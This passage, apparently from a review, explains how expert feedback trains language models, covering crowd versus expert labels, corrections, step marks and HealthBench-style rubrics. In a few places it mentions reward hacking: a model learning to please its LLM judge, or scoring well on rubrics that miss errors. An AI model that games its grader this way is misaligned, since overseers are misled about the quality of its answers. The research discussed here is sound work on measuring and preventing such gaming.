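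The method has the same weakness as Dawid–Skene. In tests without a robot, it found the right reward in about 99% of runs when reliable teachers outnumbered the consistently wrong ones. With one reliable teacher and three consistently wrong ones, it learned the reverse of the right reward every time. Real annotators are also rarely wrong so consistently, and when the unreliable teacher reversed only some answers, the method mostly ignored that teacher. Hosseini and colleagues warn that someone who persistently disagrees may hold a legitimate minority view, in which case reversing their labels would train the model against their wishes. A developer using negative weights would need to check whether the annotator had misread the scale or actually disagreed.

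*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes a program that learns from trainers who mark its actions as right or wrong. The program estimates each trainer's reliability as the marks come in, and after each attempt at a task it requests marks only for the actions it is least sure of. It learned faster in most of the tests, which included simple games, and beat the comparison methods at controlling blood sugar in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. A previously trained program supplied the feedback in place of people, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

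All three studies used simulated annotators whose errors followed rules the researchers chose. The results show that the methods can work when people err in the way the model assumes, but not how well the methods would identify the best doctor or engineer in a real pool, where reliability may change with fatigue, the subject or the instructions.

### Sending experts only the disputed items

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used real experts, two researchers with doctorates and long experience of teaching mathematics. They had written instructions for classifying what tutors do in lessons, with 29 categories and a "none" option. Six language models from different companies applied an early version of these instructions to 6,595 remarks by tutors. Without seeing the models' answers, the experts then labelled 120 remarks on which the models disagreed, 60 each,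 and explained their choices. Another language model used the experts' labels and reasons to rewrite the instructions.

The researchers tested each set of instructions by having the six models label 4,032 new remarks and combining their answers. Accuracy rose from 53.4% with the early instructions to 64.9% with the rewritten ones, compared with 57.8% for the experts' own final version, developed over six months. Each expert spent about 2.8 hours labelling and estimated having spent around 300 hours on the longer project. The researchers caution that these times aren't directly comparable, because the 300 hours covered much more than revising the instructions, and the experts did the labelling afterwards, when they already knew the material well.

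The study also had no comparison group in which experts labelled randomly chosen remarks, so it can't show how much of the gain came from focusing on disputes. The experts' reasons may have mattered more. The study covered only one project with two experts, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Still, disagreement was a useful sign of difficulty. On 825 earlier remarks that the experts had already labelled, accuracy generally fell as disagreement among three of the models increased. With the best instructions, the method of combining the six models' answers made little difference. The researchers tried eight methods, including majority voting and Dawid–Skene, and the rewritten instructions did best with all of them.

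Disagreement among models can't reveal the errors they all share. In Kohli's main dataset, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. An expert who saw only disputed items would not have seen those 29. The error-based search that Liu and colleagues used for Skywork-Reward-V2 reduces this risk because it could also select undisputed pairs.

### One expert label or several crowd labels

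The choice between one expert and several crowd workers depends mainly on the crowd's accuracy. If errors are independent, the number of crowd labels needed for a majority to match one expert who is right 90% of the time is:

| Accuracy of each crowd worker | Crowd labels needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 163 |
| 65% | 17 |
| 75% | 7 |
| 80% | 5 |

Four crowd workers who are each right 65% of the time can outvote the expert when they all agree, but they seldom do, so it takes 17 to match the expert's average accuracy. Dermatologists were advertised at $250 an hour, and Mercor offered some of its workers $16. If both take the same time per label, the dermatologist's label costs about 16 times as much as a crowd worker's, which is slightly cheaper than hiring 17 crowd workers. A software engineer at $120 an hour costs 7.5 times as much as a crowd worker, and seven crowd workers at 65% would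 reach only 80% accuracy together. But if each crowd worker is right 80% of the time, five of them are more accurate than either expert and cost less.

If crowd workers are each 65% accurate and their errors have a correlation of only 0.05, the number of workers needed rises from 17 to about 93, according to the approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. With a correlation of 0.1, no number is enough, because the accuracy of their combined labels levels off at about 84%. The human panels in Kohli's study had correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16.

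However, a reward model doesn't need every label to be correct, so a developer may do better to collect one crowd label on each of many pairs than 17 on the same pair. In the preference model, when two answers are almost equally good, the information in a label grows with the square of β. One label from an expert with a β of 2.20 therefore provides as much information as 12.6 labels from crowd workers with a β of 0.62. When the score gap is 1, the figure falls to about 5, because the expert's choice is more predictable. On this reckoning, the $250 expert is poor value, and the $120 engineer is worth the money mainly for close comparisons. But the calculation covers only random error, and extra labels can't correct a preference for fluent but wrong answers if the crowd workers share it.

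Combining crowd workers with an expert can produce more accurate labels than using either alone. Suppose three crowd workers label every question, and an expert labels only those on which they disagree. The expert is right 90% of the time and costs 16 times as much as a crowd worker. If the crowd workers are right 80% of the time, independently, the expert sees 48% of the questions, and the final labels are right 94% of the time, for two-thirds of the cost of using the expert for everything. If the crowd workers are right only 65% of the time, the expert sees 68% of the questions, accuracy is 89%, and the saving is just 13%.

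This arrangement is vulnerable to shared errors, since the expert never sees a question on which the crowd workers are unanimously wrong. If they all make the same mistake on a tenth of the questions and perform as before on the rest, accuracy falls from 94% to 85%, which is worse than using the expert alone. The developer can detect this by also sending the expert a random sample of the unanimous questions. The expert would dispute about 25 of every 100 if the workers shared this error, compared with about 11 if their errors were independent. Most of those 11 disputes would be the expert's own mistakes.

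## Training on corrections, edits and step-by-step marks

A preference label records only which of two answers an expert judged better. The expert usually also knows which sentence is wrong, why it is wrong and what should replace it. Correction data preserves some of this knowledge.

Suppose a parent asks how much liquid paracetamol to give a child who weighs 26 pounds, from a bottle with 120 mg in every 5 ml. A model replies:

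1. A single dose is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight.
2. Your child weighs 26 kilograms.
3. The dose is therefore 390 mg.
4. The liquid contains 24 mg per ml, so give about 16 ml.

The model has mistaken pounds for kilograms, so the dose is more than twice what it should be. A doctor who spots this can supply four kinds of training data:

| What the doctor provides | How the developer uses it |
|---|---|
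| A corrected answer (11.8 kg, 177 mg, about 7.4 ml) | As a demonstration for the model to imitate |
| The corrected answer alongside the draft | As a preference pair in which the corrected answer wins |
| A note that 26 is the weight in pounds and needs converting | As input to a model that revises drafts |
| Marks on the steps (step 1 correct, step 2 wrong) | As training data for a reward model that scores steps |

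### Edits as demonstrations and preference pairs

Training a model to imitate the corrected answer raises the probability of every word in it, including the many words the model had already written, without marking the few that the doctor changed. A preference pair made of the original and corrected answers isolates those changes, because the two versions are otherwise almost the same. A language model calculates an answer's probability word by word, so the words before the first change contribute equally to both versions and cancel out in direct preference optimization. Two separately generated answers would also differ in length, tone and layout, and the model might learn from those differences instead.

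Training on a draft and its corrected version can become unstable when the two are very similar. Direct preference optimization rewards the model only for making the corrected version more likely relative to the draft. If each starts with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the corrected version to 5% and the draft to 1%, the objective improves even though the model now produces the corrected version half as often. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) found that training on pairs that differed by a single revision could fail catastrophically, and mostly used a variant of the method designed for similar pairs.

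Whether imitation or preference training works better depends partly on how thorough the edits are. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, had a language model play a user who edits summaries and emails to fit a hidden list of preferences. A thorough user applied the whole list, while a partial user applied only some of it each time. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the edits, then measured how much a thorough user still had to change, relative to the length of the answer:

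| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training a model to imitate edited summaries helped a lot when the edits were thorough, but hardly at all when they were partial. A half-corrected answer is a poor example to copy, but it is still better than the draft, so it can serve as the preferred answer in a preference pair. But training on preference pairs made one set of summaries worse than no training did. Models trained on preference pairs also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers trimmed the repetition before scoring.

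Misra and colleagues also prove a limit on what a model can learn by imitating an editor. Suppose the editor has at least a 30% chance of turning any given draft into the ideal answer. Under their assumptions about how people edit, the edited answers are then at most 70% as far from the ideal as the drafts were. A model that only imitates the edits can't close the remaining distance, however many such edits it sees. Collecting new edits on the improved model's drafts can reduce the distance further, to at most 34% of the original after three rounds in all, but the ideal is still the editor's own.

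Developers can also combine edits with ordinary comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta had annotators improve some of the answers they had chosen, so that the edited answer ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. This helps when both original answers are wrong. If the dose in another draft were 30 ml, the doctor would prefer the draft with 16 ml, and a simple comparison would reward an overdose. Editing the preferred draft adds an answer with a safe dose, ranked above both. When Meta taught the model to use tools such as search engines, annotators chose between two messages at each turn, or edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from that message, so an early mistake didn't spoil the rest of the example.

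### What small edits teach

People who use AI at work already edit its drafts, so developers can collect those edits with almost no extra effort. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) proposed PRELUDE, a framework that learns from these edits without retraining the model. After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that seems to explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new document, the system finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt.

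Over 200 rounds with GPT-4 playing the user, PRELUDE reduced the total amount of editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. In a small human check, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred PRELUDE's summary to the best rival method's in 11 pairs. But the system could reduce editing without identifying the user's preference. In the version that did best on emails, the description matched the right preference out of four only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The hidden preferences were nearly all about style, such as emojis, short sentences or a question-and-answer format, so the results don't show whether the method could learn to avoid a dosing error.

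Real experts' edits can be mostly about style too. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors edited AI answers to patients and found most of the answers accurate. They corrected some errors, but mainly made the answers shorter, more conversational and more reassuring. Such edits would give a model many more examples of style changes than of medical corrections. To teach medical content, a developer would have to separate the factual corrections from the rest or give them more weight.

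Some edits add facts that were missing from the model's inputs. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, reviewed clinicians' edits to notes drafted by a commercial AI product. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained added information that the model's inputs did not directly support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that the model never received. The addition may be correct, but a model trained to imitate it learns to supply details without evidence.

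An edit also keeps most of the draft's structure, which can limit what the expert thinks to change. A doctor writing to the parent from scratch might begin by asking whether the child has already had another medicine containing paracetamol. A doctor correcting the draft may fix the arithmetic without thinking to add the question. Training on that correction improves the model's own approach but doesn't teach it the one the doctor would have taken.

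### Writers' edits as a measure of quality

Edits can also train a reward model where no answer key exists. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, making about eight changes to each. Every paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, both to pick the better version and to predict the scores.

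The best model trained on the edits picked the better text 74.3% of the time, averaged over five datasets of writing comparisons, while OpenAI's o3, which had no such training, scored 64.3%. The trained model's lead came entirely from two datasets. In one, the task amounted to telling human writing from AI writing, and a commercial AI detector scored 100%. The other came from the same collection of edited paragraphs as the training data. On the remaining three, o3 averaged 70.8% and the trained model 66.3%. The trained model did no better than chance on the only dataset labelled by crowd workers. This may reflect noisy votes or a difference in taste.

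A test with nine professional writers gives better evidence that the reward model had learned something useful. The researchers had language models write 100 drafts and 20 edited versions of each, and discarded any version that the reward model scored below the draft. The writers then ranked the draft, a random remaining version and the highest-scoring version, without being told which was which. The highest-scoring version had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random version and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores were more than a point apart.

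Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained their model only on AI paragraphs and edited versions of them, so it wasn't fully able to reward better human writing. They later retrained it with 180 passages that people had written from scratch, so that they could compare AI writing with that of award-winning authors.

### Written criticism and models that revise

Written criticism can explain an error without requiring the critic to fix it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, built a system in which one model writes a draft, a second criticises it and a third revises it. They used the same prompts and answers as the comparisons in Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators criticised about 82,000 answers, and a separate group edited some 14,000 of them to address the criticism. The editors skipped answers that most annotators had found perfect or useless, since a useless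 answer would have needed complete rewriting, so the revising model didn't learn from either kind.

At first, the revising model learned only by imitation, and it returned about 30% of drafts unchanged even when the criticism identified a clear fault. The researchers think this happened because human editors keep most of a draft. If an editor changes 10 words in a 300-word answer, a model that copies the draft still gets about 97% of the words right. The researchers then trained a reward model to score good edits above unchanged drafts and edits that ignored the criticism. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying.

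With drafts from an NVIDIA model of 70 billion parameters, the Arena Hard scores were:

| System | Arena Hard |
|---|---|
| Draft only | 85.0 |
| Drafting model criticises and revises its own work | 84.6 |
| Trained critic, drafting model revises | 85.4 |
| Trained reviser without criticism | 84.5 |
| Trained critic and reviser, imitation only | 86.4 |
| Trained critic and reviser, with reinforcement learning | 87.0 |

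Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so no single comparison in the table is decisive. The overall pattern suggests the human criticism helped on hard prompts, but on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of easier prompts, the reviser without criticism did best. A weaker drafting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, gained much more on Arena Hard, rising from 62.4 to 74.8.

Generating more drafts and criticism helped further. With eight drafts and 16 useful criticisms of each, the system reached 91.0, compared with 88.5 for picking the best of 16 drafts. In a small human test, annotators judged the full system's answer better than the original model's on 16 prompts, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If neither system were better, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

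Training on the revised answers can also improve a model's first attempts. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on them, its first-attempt score rose from 62.4 to 88.8. Much of that gain probably came from imitating the stronger NVIDIA model that wrote the drafts. But the NVIDIA model also improved, from 85.0 to 88.4, when trained on the revised versions of its own drafts.

Annotators can give useful criticism without writing much. CH-Wang and colleagues had four people highlight what they liked and disliked in long answers and tick reasons from a list. The model that wrote the answers then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version formed a preference pair with the one before. Annotating two answers this way took 455 seconds on average, compared with 419 for just choosing the better one.

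Human judges gave the model trained on these revisions an Elo rating of 1,634, compared with 1,465 for one trained on ordinary comparisons. At that gap, it would be expected to win about 73% of contests between the two, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap is 4 to 247 points. Training only to imitate the final rewrites brought no improvement (1,377, against 1,383 for the original model). The four annotators rarely highlighted the same passages, but they didn't necessarily disagree, since each might have agreed with the others' criticisms.

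### Marking each step

When an answer depends on a chain of reasoning, an expert can mark each step. In the paracetamol example, a label on the final answer records only that 16 ml is wrong. Marks on the steps show that the formula in step 1 is correct and that the error is in step 2. The calculations in steps 3 and 4 are correct given the wrong weight, but a model trained only on the final label has to infer which step caused the error.

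In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on competition mathematics. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first error. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution. To join the project, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. They produced about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions had a wrong final answer but scored highly with the current reward model, so they were known to contain mistakes that the model had not detected.

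The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. If it gave the four paracetamol steps 0.99, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95, the answer would score 0.04. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It scored 72.9% on more than 200 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, choosing from 100 solutions to each. On the same questions, a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

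The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with smaller models. They used the large step-level reward model in place of human annotators and gave the small models identical solutions with different kinds of label. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Labelling convincing wrong solutions also made the data about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random. These results show that step marks help select good solutions. They don't show whether step marks produce a better policy, because the researchers never used the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

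### Replacing human step labels

Researchers have since developed many ways to avoid paying people to mark steps. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes manual labelling as accurate but expensive, slow and hard to scale in fields that need expertise. The best-known alternative, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue a solution several times from a given step. If many continuations reach the known final answer, the step counts as good. OmegaPRM uses tree search to collect such labels more efficiently.

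Continuations measure whether a model can still reach the right answer after a step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct. A model might later correct the mix-up between pounds and kilograms, making step 2 look sound. On a hard problem, it might fail even after a correct step. The method also needs a known final answer, which many medical and legal questions lack.

Formal tools can check some steps directly. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses the logic checker Z3 to label individual steps, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to help train a model that judges proofs written in ordinary language. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses models to verify the steps, so it needs no human labels or known answers.

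Automatic labels are less reliable when judging a step takes judgement. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a system that searches for information and then answers. The researchers labelled 50 examples themselves and agreed with the model on 84% of steps. When a frontier model checked the labels, agreement was high on final answers (a kappa of 0.82), moderate on searches (0.52) and barely above chance on reasoning steps (0.12). Reasoning steps were judged on whether they added useful new information, which is a vague standard.

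In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) tried automatic labels in biology, where expert labels are especially expensive. The task was to predict how reducing the activity of one gene would affect another. A small model wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning. Another model judged each step under three prompts, three small models tried to continue from it, and the majority result of these checks became the step's label. The researchers then measured how much the checks agreed on each step and on the 20 steps most similar to it, and used this to select 100,000 chains with a balanced mix of reliable and doubtful labels.

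On a cell type not seen in training, using the reward model to choose among eight answers gave an F1 score of about 64.5% when it was trained on the selected chains and 64.0% when it was trained on the full set. When a different model wrote the answers, training on the selected chains gave slightly lower scores (68.4% to 69.7%) than training on the full set (70.6%). The selection therefore saved a lot of data without clearly improving the results. Reward models trained on OpenAI's human step labels scored about 57.5%, but those labels concerned mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show that automatic labels are better than a biologist's would be.

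The biology study also scored only the final predictions, so it can't show whether the reward model can identify sound biological reasoning. The models that supplied the labels all came from the Qwen3 family, so they may make the same mistakes. Chan and colleagues warn that the method "is not a substitute for expert judgment".

Human step marks have a different weakness because the expert must be able to follow the model's reasoning. OpenAI's annotators had short, separate steps and the correct final answer to help them. A doctor reading a long argument about an unfamiliar drug interaction may have neither, and may mark a correct but unusual step as wrong. The reward model would then learn to penalize that reasoning, even when it leads to the right answer.

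## Training on scoring criteria written by experts

To write a rubric for a prompt, an expert lists what an answer should and shouldn't contain and gives each criterion a weight. An LLM judge then checks each answer against the list, and the weighted total becomes the reward. The same rubric can be used for any answer to that prompt, whereas a preference comparison, an edit or a mark on a step applies only to the particular answer being judged. With those kinds of feedback, each time the model writes a different answer, an expert has to judge it or a reward model has to predict the expert's judgment.

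Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the term to educational measurement. In the most detailed rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question. Suppose a doctor writes three criteria for the parent's question about paracetamol, and the model's answer meets the first and third:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a dose of about 7.4 ml | +10 | Yes |
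| Asks whether the child has had another medicine containing paracetamol | +5 | No |
| Tells the parent to repeat the dose whenever the fever returns | −8 | Yes |

An answer meets a criterion with negative points when it makes the mistake described. This answer earns 10 points and loses 8, leaving 2 of a possible 15, or 13%. With a penalty of only 3 points, the same dangerous answer would score 47%, so setting the weights takes as much medical judgement as writing the criteria.

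### HealthBench

The best-known expert rubrics are in HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI Forum's *Introducing HealthBench* describes 5,000 conversations about health, built with the help of 262 physicians in 60 countries. Each conversation has its own rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, and whether the model asks for missing information and recognises an emergency.

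The language model GPT-4.1 does the grading. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. This is a modest standard. In the data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, 186 physicians checked answers against 34 of the criteria, nearly always in pairs, and disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance. Corrected for chance, their actual agreement of 77.5% gives a kappa of only about 0.36. They disagreed most, in 30% of cases, about whether an answer sought enough context.

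Newer LLM judges don't clearly do better. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, compared several on 52 of the original cases, using a balanced F1 score that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The judges' agreement with physicians scored 0.667 to 0.674, while physicians' agreement with each other scored 0.728. When two physicians graded the same answer for the Japanese version, their total scores differed by an average of 23.5 percentage points. A benchmark can average such differences over thousands of answers, but training uses the score of each answer.

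Scores on the original test rose quickly, with OpenAI reporting 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for o3. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a harder test, HealthBench Professional, in which about a third of the examples come from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses in models. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) gives scores on this test of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and internet access. By July 2026, *HealthBench Professional* (LLM Reference) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5, but this score was adjusted for answer length and may not be comparable with the earlier figures.

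The physicians' lower score doesn't by itself show that they gave worse advice. Rubrics favor answers that cover every listed point, but a doctor may deliberately write a short reply. Direct comparison gives better evidence. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians. OpenAI ran both the comparison and the benchmark itself.

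### Rubrics as rewards

The same kind of score can train a model. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 medical prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them against a rubric for that prompt. A rubric with ten criteria would guide 160 judgements each time its prompt was used, with no further work from experts.

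For their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write the medical rubrics from reference answers. One rubric is for a case of a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric's two "essential" criteria are applying the formula and recommending the smaller dose. Three "important" criteria cover the reason for a partial dose, the calculation steps and the patient's data. An "optional" criterion covers the meaning of one test result, and a "pitfall" criterion covers failing to mention the risk of overcorrection.

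The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. One added up fixed weights (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall). The other showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked best overall. Compared with training on ratings given without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. A relative gain of 31% would take a score from 20% to about 26%. One generic list of criteria for every prompt worked less well.

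GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in the final test, so part of the gain could come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. The multiple-choice GPQA questions have known answers, so the smaller gain there is more convincing. Rubrics worked only slightly better than having the judge rate each answer against the reference answer, so much of the benefit may come from giving the judge expert information in any form.

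### Why partial credit helps

Gunjal and colleagues trained with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, and each answer i with reward r_i gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

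Only differences within the group matter, so the scale of a rubric has no effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that also awards points for each mistake an answer avoids. This formula would give the paracetamol answer 10 of 23 points, or 43%, instead of 13%. The advantages would be identical, because the formula only shifts and rescales every score in the same way.

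With an all-or-nothing reward, the model often learns nothing from a prompt. If the answers in a group all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, which leaves no differences to learn from. For G independent answers with a success rate p, the chance of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight answers and a success rate of 10%, it is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or 43%. At a 1% success rate it is 92%, so the model learns the least from the hardest prompts. Writing 16 answers instead of eight lowers the 43% to 19%, but doubles the computation needed to generate them.

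A rubric can rank wrong answers, since one may meet three criteria and another only one. But GRPO also magnifies small differences. If seven answers score 0.80 and the eighth scores 0.81, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. If the extra 0.01 came from the judge's mistake, the model learns from that mistake as strongly as it would from a real difference in quality.

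### Turning about 100 expert judgements into a reward

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, developed a method for stretching scarce expert time at Vanguard, an investment company. They trained a small model to rewrite a user's question as a better search query. The method has four steps:

1. **Elicit.** Experts grade about 100 pairs of questions and rewrites. They give each a 0, 1 or 2 for whether the retrieved documents answer the question, and explain why.
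2. **Distil.** The researchers turn the explanations into four weighted criteria for an LLM judge. These are keeping the user's intent (0.35), keeping names and other key details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15).
3. **Validate.** They check the judge's scores against expert labels they had held back, and confirm that it ranks good rewrites above poor ones.
4. **Train.** They combine the rubric score with an automatic measure of the search results, and train the model with GRPO.

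The judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. A rewrite with full marks on everything except a 1 for specificity would get 0.875. The results were:

| Method | Recall@3 | Groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% | Not applicable |
| All-or-nothing reward | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded search reward | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded search reward plus rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

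Recall@3 is the share of questions for which the top three results include the answer. The headline gain of up to 6% is how far the rubric beat the all-or-nothing reward, in percentage points. But training on the all-or-nothing reward made searches worse than not rewriting the question at all. The rubric improved on not rewriting by only 2.1 points.

The graded search reward gave the model far more groups to learn from but did no better than the original questions on this measure. Partial credit therefore wasn't enough, and the rubric's content seems to have mattered. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher with the rubric (0.755 against 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1). However, Bansal and colleagues didn't test a rubric written without experts, so they can't show that the experts' contribution caused the improvement.

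The experiments used Natural Questions, a set of general rather than financial questions. The automatic half of the reward also checked whether a passage contained a known correct answer. A financial company would often have no such answer, so the study hasn't yet shown that the method works in the setting that motivated it.

### Do experts need to write the criteria?

Some training experiments suggest that models can write rubrics roughly as well as physicians. In *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model combines them into one. The copy then writes a rubric of at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe the combined answer. GPT-4o checks new answers against these criteria, and each answer's reward is the share it meets.

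Jayalath and colleagues tried this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on HealthBench conversations. The self-written rubrics worked about as well as physicians' rubrics for two of the models, and better than a judge's direct ratings for all three. The method stops helping once a model's answers become too similar, because combining them then adds little.

Gunjal and colleagues made a similar comparison by training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others:

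| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct ratings | 23.9% |
| Ratings against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics matched physicians' rubrics in both studies, even though physicians also wrote the test criteria, which should have given their rubrics an advantage. In the second study, the model's rubrics did so only when it had reference answers, which Gunjal and colleagues treat as a stand-in for expert guidance. Experts may not need to write the criteria themselves if the rubric draws on their knowledge in some other way.

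Model-written rubrics did much worse than human-written ones in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tests judging rather than training. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer 58% of the time with its own rubrics and 85% of the time with human-written ones. Using only two human criteria per pair gave 75% accuracy, while generating up to 32 rubrics automatically left accuracy at about 57%.

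The model-written rubrics often did not account for flaws in the question. One user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric gave credit for asking for the rate. The model-written one was based on the arithmetic, so the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%.

These results are compatible because the studies tested different things. The training studies used small models, which probably had many common faults that any sensible checklist would catch. *RubricBench* concentrates on cases that mislead judges. As a model improves, its remaining errors may look more like those cases, so expert criteria could matter more for strong models than the training studies suggest. None of these studies trained a frontier model with both kinds of rubric, which would test this directly.

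Experts can also revise a draft rubric instead of writing one from scratch. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models wrote rubrics more like human ones when shown examples from similar questions. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), model-written rubrics for scientific writing began as long lists of content to cover, and they scored AI text above experts' own writing. The experts' writing scored higher only after the rubrics had been revised four times against examples of expert writing. *Rubricon* (2026) presents a method for generating rubrics automatically and describes the time saved as enormous, but still recommends that experts always review the results.

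### Errors that no criterion covers

Even an expert's rubric can only penalise what somebody thought to include. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting one medical error into otherwise unchanged answers, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care. Across HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the rubrics often gave the original and altered answers the same score, in one illustration even when the error was a hundredfold overdose. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers from HealthBench. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

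The paracetamol rubric could fail in the same way. An answer could give the right dose and then wrongly say that ibuprofen is safe for a child with kidney disease. It would lose no points, because none of the three criteria mentions ibuprofen.

Rubrics that include specific facts are better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues used detailed model-written rubrics to score pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers. They counted ties as half right, so an accuracy of 0.5 would mean that the scores didn't distinguish the two. On the hardest pairs, accuracy was 0.79 with the full rubric. Removing the criteria that checked facts lowered it to 0.66 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. Detailed criteria also reduced the differences between stronger and weaker judges, because the rubric supplied knowledge that the weaker judges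 lacked.

Adding criteria for known types of error helped, but someone has to predict those errors first. Checking claims against retrieved sources caught some unexpected errors. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers.

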